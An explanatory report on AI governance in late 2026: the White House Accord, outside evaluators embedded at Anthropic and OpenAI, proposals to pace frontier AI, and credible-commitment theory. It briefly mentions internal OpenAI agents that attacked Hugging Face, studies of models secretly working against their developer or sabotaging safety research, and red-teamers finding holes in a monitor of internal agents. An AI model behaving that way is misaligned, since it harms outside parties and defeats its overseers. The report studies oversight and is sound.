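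Each company picks and presumably pays its own auditor. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. The Accord is weaker here than the Illinois law, which requires publication. The company must fix any fault the auditor finds, but it has no deadline and does not have to keep the model off the market in the meantime.

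Companies can withdraw from the Accord without legal penalty. Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding". However, a company that left would risk angering Trump, whose administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. That risk is a real deterrent, but its strength depends on what he cares about. Earlier on the day of the signing, he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, so he might well object less to a skipped audit than to a delayed product.

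Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force may be the group he had described.

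The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Trump compared the document to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called it only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation. Zuckerberg and Huang, by contrast, had opposed the administration's earlier plan for a public-private regulator. The Accord is so short partly because it contains only what all six could accept.

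Outside experts were divided too. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents, and he expected the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. The Associated Press pointed out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised or had committed to it before. All but Nvidia and xAI had joined the first White House commitments in 2023.

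The Accord is most useful as a common minimum. A board committee that receives written warnings cannot easily claim later that it knew nothing, which could matter in a lawsuit. But the Accord omits a continuing outside presence in every company and limits on the rate of progress, the two features of Amodei's plan that went beyond self-policing.

### The Senate

A binding federal law had looked possible in mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it combined the veto Amodei had asked for in June with the preemption OpenAI and Google had wanted since 2025.

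By the morning of September 29, talks between the parties had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting that day. He promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

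A separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also failed to pass the Senate that week because a Republican objected. The Senate often handles such bills by unanimous consent, which is quick but lets a single senator block a bill. Warner promised to keep trying. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax authority, passed.

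## What outside evaluators may see and publish, autumn 2026

The White House Accord committed each company to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator, but let the company decide what the outsider could see. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their terms in October and November 2026. At Anthropic, METR got nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI gave four organizations narrower assignments. Both companies can have confidential evidence removed before publication, and in November METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind one of its assessments.

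### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, a month after Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to account publicly for safety decisions that rest partly on confidential information.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members have desks, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The team can therefore observe how Anthropic trains its models and whether its safeguards work.

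Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It says it withholds architecture because METR also works with other developers and a leak would be damaging, while architecture rarely matters to a risk assessment. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval. The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps them separate from the rest of its staff. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

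METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as passages that reproduce confidential intellectual property. But Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reported. METR can tell readers how much access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified.

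Amodei had promised "ongoing" access, so the arrangement is meant to continue beyond a single report. Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or the government should eventually pay evaluators. Neither source of funding exists yet, so it was discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would pay for part of the work themselves, according to 春夏冬. METR can probably afford this, because it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August.

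### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. For evaluators in the first tier, Anthropic decides what they need for a narrow investigation and must approve what they publish. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, the only evaluator in the third tier, is subject to the same kind of redactions but also has employee-like access.

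SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February risk report. It received the unredacted chapter and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review. SecureBio is now reviewing the August report, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio broader access after that review.

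The consulting firm Accenture is to evaluate Anthropic's models and test its safeguards. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy. Anthropic's own definition of an independent evaluator rules out financial dependence on the company. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the people who run the partnership may still feel dependent on Anthropic.

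### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's terms have become less restrictive since 2025. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required OpenAI's written approval before an evaluator published anything. Under *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

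Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as OpenAI trains them. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults.

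Apollo Research's six-person team has four months for its embedded evaluation pilot at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

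The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of a report when no records support it.

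Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI starts in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. The restriction is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so someone with authority over the company should learn of any danger. The committee also hears disputes about redactions that OpenAI's executives cannot settle.

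In September Altman had promised to do the same as Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of that pledge, and Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's assignment resembled contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, and its work may well make the models safer, but hiring experts to help a company's engineers does not subject the company to an outside check.

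### What the other companies offer

Earlier in the year, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public details could appear in the public one. METR planned to be able to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

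Microsoft, Google and xAI also accepted the EU Code's rules on outside evaluation, and Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord. Neither text requires a company to give evaluators office space or unrestricted access to its internal systems.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Conditions of access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safeguards, including during training | Six people with employee-like access; some categories of information excluded | Its own analysis, without approval; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
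| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks | For the February report, the full chapter and 110 more pages | A review that Anthropic could redact or block |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays | More limited rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some staff statements |
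| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run | Its findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's | Some lessons and findings; the main audience is OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; OpenAI approves the staff | A report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
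| METR at Google and Meta, early 2026 | Internal models and how the companies monitor AI | A single exercise, designed for repetition | Non-public details only with the company's approval |
| Evaluators for Microsoft and xAI under the EU Code | The most capable models | Exceptions for similar models and a shortage of evaluators | Reports go to the EU's AI Office; the company publishes summaries where safety requires it |

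### The dismissals at OpenAI

Five weeks before it announced its pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

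Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might tell an evaluator something important and break a confidentiality rule by doing so. Either way, the case matters for the pilots because evaluators need employees to tell them which records to ask for and which official explanations to doubt. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with METR may say as little as possible, even if the company now permits the conversation. Clear written rules on what staff may discuss would help, as would a promise not to punish honest mistakes. Mowshowitz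 reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the pilots unacceptable.

### What the evaluators have found

On October 20, METR published its first findings since the October announcement. It had done the work under older terms that let Anthropic redact or block the review, but Anthropic did neither. METR agreed with Anthropic's August risk report that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. According to 春夏冬, METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. METR did not think the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

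METR had also read the private version of the risk report, which described cases of worrying behavior and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. METR concluded from these cases that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that some ways a model might sabotage safety research were more likely. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items, which someone testing the finished model from outside could not have known to ask for.

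The second set of findings, from November 5, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

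METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. It was based partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable ways of analyzing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

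Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader right than the one it announced in October. The assessment states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but it found some of them hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

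Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing a faster way to build AI would work against its call to slow down. But outsiders cannot check METR's estimate without the evidence, and METR thought much of that evidence could support more than one interpretation. The October terms might not have changed the outcome, because Anthropic would still decide what counted as confidential intellectual property.

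Even so, the assessment revealed that Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was closer to two than the company had made clear. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private report was just below two, and that the report called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

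An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks trying to get around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, METR reported on October 22. A METR employee had found similar weaknesses at Anthropic in March.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's October announcement repeats Amodei's comparison with the examiners inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than anyone outside, so an examiner working inside it can notice trouble before it threatens the public. METR's position is similar in that it also reads confidential records and talks to the people who take the risks.

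Bank examiners have more power than METR when they disagree with the company they are examining. American law gives them the right to inspect a bank's records and question its officers. The bank cannot make them leave, and their agency can fine it or order it to change its practices. METR has only the rights in its contract, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic would get bad publicity if it threw METR out after a critical report, but a company facing a much more damaging report might accept that.

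Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Bank examiners can also grow close to bankers, but government ethics rules restrict the examiners' financial interests and some of the jobs they can take after they leave. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots do include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods.

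METR can speak publicly, which is an advantage over bank examiners. Regulators generally keep examination reports and ratings secret, partly because a bad rating could start a run on a bank. They don't need publicity because they have other ways to make a bank act. METR depends on publication, so a redaction weakens it much more than it would weaken a regulator.

Legal power alone is not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Banking supervisors rate American banks on a common scale, but AI evaluators have no equivalent. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned in October that inconsistent methods make AI evaluators' results hard to compare.

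Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026, to propose how governments could help embedded evaluators get funding and access and stay independent, according to EconoTimes. A law could give METR a right to remain at Anthropic, which it does not have under any contract with the company.

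## November 2026: proposals for federal law and for limits on capability

Two months after the White House Accord, Congress still had not passed an AI safety law. On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Dario Amodei published principles for such a law, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis endorsed a global pact that the British prime minister had called for that day. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Axios had reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought it was no longer safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models.

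### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. This duty would therefore cover internal agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents.

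Government agencies, or private testers they license, would also have to test frontier models. The government could block a release, internal training or internal use if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (the essay, quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The power over training is an important addition to the power over releases that Amodei had asked for in June. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic.

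In September, Amodei considered two methods of pacing. One would cap the computing power companies use for research on making models more capable. The other would block any model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers the thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks the thresholds and the power to block models together come close to a license to train.

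Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, prefers the cap. An agency can count chips, but to decide whether to block a model it would have to judge whether the model's safeguards were good enough, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes about that. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

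Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, while OpenAI's June blueprint would have overridden state laws on the same risks. He also thinks complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued.

### The wait before a model helps build the next

The speed limit is Amodei's newest idea. AI already does routine work on its own development, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, models could build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should allow it.

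He proposes separating the two by having companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model with "significantly greater" capabilities to help improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished training such a model on March 1 could not use it to develop the next one until April 30. In the meantime, its researchers could continue with an older model, and evaluators could look for faults that the new model might pass on to later ones.

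Lifland estimates that the rule would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

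### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for any model that advances the frontier. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The line between this work and other uses may be hard to police, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Embedded evaluators could check how staff use the model.

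Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the six-week delay to improve the models' alignment and better protect their weights, and will wait longer if it has not made enough progress. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

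Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Dozens of its technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were moving, including several of the most senior capability leads. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

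Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay can therefore shrink Anthropic's lead while doing little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, which he estimates would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research.

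Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

### OpenAI's two principles

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give a different reason for limits. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Making each model safe would therefore not be enough, because the gap between AI and people could itself be dangerous.

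Their first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This is close to Amodei's idea of pacing, but he would put an agency in charge.

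Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. They also set no date for an agreement. Their post is less specific about enforcement than the one they signed in 2023.

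In a short commentary with the same title as the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what the post requires of OpenAI today, but a rule that made developers prove their safeguards could be strict if someone independent judged the proof.

Others asked why OpenAI did not simply slow down. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it. OpenAI answers that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI does face real competition. The day before the post, Google DeepMind had credited recent gains in Gemini to AI's help in improving itself.

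### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI suggests measuring progress toward a threshold by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea the week before and published OpenAI's scores. Amodei credited OpenAI for the measure.

Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word). It scores well if it gave high probabilities to the words that actually follow. For a passage of N words, the formula is:

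perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first word it had to predict, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. Suppose the passage begins "The doctor" and continues "washed her hands". A model gives "washed" a probability of 1/8, "her" 1/4 and "hands" 1/2. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A stronger model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. If companies agreed on a limit of 3, they could build the weaker model freely but would have to prove their safeguards before building the stronger one.

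This score takes little compute to calculate. It changes gradually as models improve, whereas an ordinary exam can't measure further improvement once a model gets full marks. But scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text and adjusts for differences in how models split text into tokens. The text also has to stay secret, since a model trained on it would predict it too well.

It is harder to know how well perplexity tracks danger. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at tasks such as coding and hacking, which can add dangerous abilities without improving the prediction of ordinary text. Perplexity also does not directly measure how far AI has surpassed people, because language models have for years been better than people at predicting the next word. Someone would still have to decide which score was too far ahead, and OpenAI says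 society must make that decision.

### Britain's proposed pact

On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a House of Commons committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). He asked countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the same principle. Burnham wants a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies, which includes the United States and China.

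The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain would probably face American resistance. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Burnham told the UN in September he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", hours after President Trump promised to resist attempts to rein in AI. G20 members decide by consensus, and their declarations are not legally binding.

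Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed Burnham's call and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". In July he had proposed a standards body led by the United States, so his support for a pact among all the G20 countries suggests he is open to a broader arrangement. He did not say what Google would do if the pact failed.

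Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". That sentence did not specify what kind of regulation, whereas Microsoft's 2023 plan had explained which models and data centers should need a license. VandeHei and Allen wrote that "all the top labs" had spoken out, but they listed no new statement from Meta or xAI.

### Inspection across borders

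The three main proposals differ most in who would check compliance:

| | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's post | The Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days; capability thresholds | Capability relative to people | Humans keep control of AI |
| Who checks? | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not stated | Independent checkers |
| Who can stop a model? | The government | Not stated | Left to negotiation |
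| When? | Once a law passes | No date | Burnham wants a deal in 2027 |
| Inspection across borders? | No | No | Only if the members agree to it |

Amodei also intends his principles for other countries' laws, but each country would then check its own developers. OpenAI's post does not name an inspector. The British pact comes closest to providing for international inspection, because its members could agree to let outsiders do the independent checks. But they could also leave the checks to national bodies such as UK AISI, which would not require international inspection.

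Lifland argues that this is a serious gap in Amodei's plan. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. Amodei puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of American models by the full 90 days, the United States would lose about six months of its lead after two generations and nearly a year after four. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

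Amodei wants to slow China by other means. He supports three bills to tighten export controls, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a slowdown.

Current safety methods are weak, which is a problem for all these plans. UK AISI says the methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If regulators demanded strong proof before each threshold, companies might have to stop at the first one, but thresholds that required only weak proof would have little effect.

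### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many businesses building small custom models cannot.

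Sacks also criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 computing operations, saying that the leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had made a similar complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

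The computing threshold looks low, but Anthropic's June framework combined it with a test of revenue and research spending that would exempt most startups. A law that kept this test might still cover a large drug or car company that trained one big model, unless the law counted only spending on AI research.

The waiting period would also mainly affect the leading companies, because it would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A smaller company trying to catch up could use its own models immediately. The speed limit is therefore an odd choice for a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals, though the testing and evaluation requirements would still impose the fixed costs that Sacks described.

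VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates reply differently, warning that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. That warning supports covering more developers, so it does not address the complaint about cost.

In September, according to Constantin (2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*), Sacks said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. Amodei replies that society needs both. Mowshowitz agrees because he does not think the threat of lawsuits gives companies a strong enough incentive to prevent harm.

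Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, according to Parekh, but President Trump would have to sign it, and in September he promised never to stifle AI's growth.

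## Credible commitments or cheap talk

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next models by six weeks. The same day, OpenAI called for limits on AI that would restrict OpenAI only if others agreed to them. Both companies wanted AI development to go more carefully, but only Anthropic's announcement involved an immediate sacrifice. Economists and political scientists have studied since the 1950s what a listener can learn from statements that require the speaker to give something up and from statements that don't.

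### What a free statement can tell

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that it can still be informative. In one example, Sally applies to a firm that has a demanding job and an easy job. If she would prefer the demanding job when her ability is high and the easy job when it is low, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing.

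Most real cases fall in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a speaker who knows more than the listener and whose interests partly overlap with the listener's. The speaker reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and can be more precise when their interests are closer.

An AI company and a regulator both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the company wants fewer delays. Under the cheap-talk model, the company's non-binding statements are therefore likely to be informative but vague. OpenAI's 2023 prediction that the world would need "something like an IAEA" fits this pattern well. It was reasonable evidence that OpenAI saw a danger, but it was little guide to which restrictions the company would accept.

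### Why cost matters

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked how an employer can identify able applicants when everyone claims to be able. Education can distinguish them, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it is easier for able people to get.

In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able worker is worth 1. A unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the able worker gains by studying, because 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. The less able worker would end up with only 0.5 by studying, so chooses not to. If the employer required only 0.8 units, the less able worker would study too and end up with 1.2, so the employer could no longer tell the two apart by their education.

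A costly act shows that a company is sincere only if the same act would have cost an insincere company more.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there are 200 AI companies, of which 100 would accept strict outside inspection and 100 would fight it. Of the willing companies, 95 say publicly that they favor inspection. So do 90 of the unwilling ones, because saying so is free. The probability that a company making the statement is willing is:

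95 / (95 + 90) = 51%

An observer who started at 50% has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that 60 willing companies and 10 unwilling ones let inspectors in immediately. For a company that does this, the probability is:

60 / (60 + 10) = 86%

Access is still an imperfect signal, since 40 willing companies kept inspectors out, perhaps because they feared leaks. Only 5 willing companies and 10 unwilling ones declined to make the free statement, so the probability that a company is willing falls to 33% if it declines. A company therefore loses more by staying silent than it gains by speaking, which may be one reason so many speak.

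### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described how people can make their positions believable by giving up the freedom to change them. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller knows he won't pay it. However, the seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet.

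A promiser can also stake its reputation, but Schelling points out that this works only if the public knows both the promise and the outcome. He adds that the terms of a credible threat should leave as little room as possible for judgment, and the same is true of a promise. The companies' promises often fail these tests. The Seoul signatories left room for judgment by promising to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and a company that redacts an evaluator's evidence makes it harder for the public to know the outcome.

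In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways national leaders can make themselves credible. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

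CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It counts a public commitment to test models as tying one's hands, and spending on test facilities as a sunk cost. It also describes "installment costs", which continue into the future, such as sustained verification. Anthropic's decision to admit METR fits that description. But a public commitment ties a company's hands only if someone punishes it for breaking the commitment.

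### "We will if others do"

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Farrell and Rabin discuss a promise much like this in a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets a payoff of 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8.

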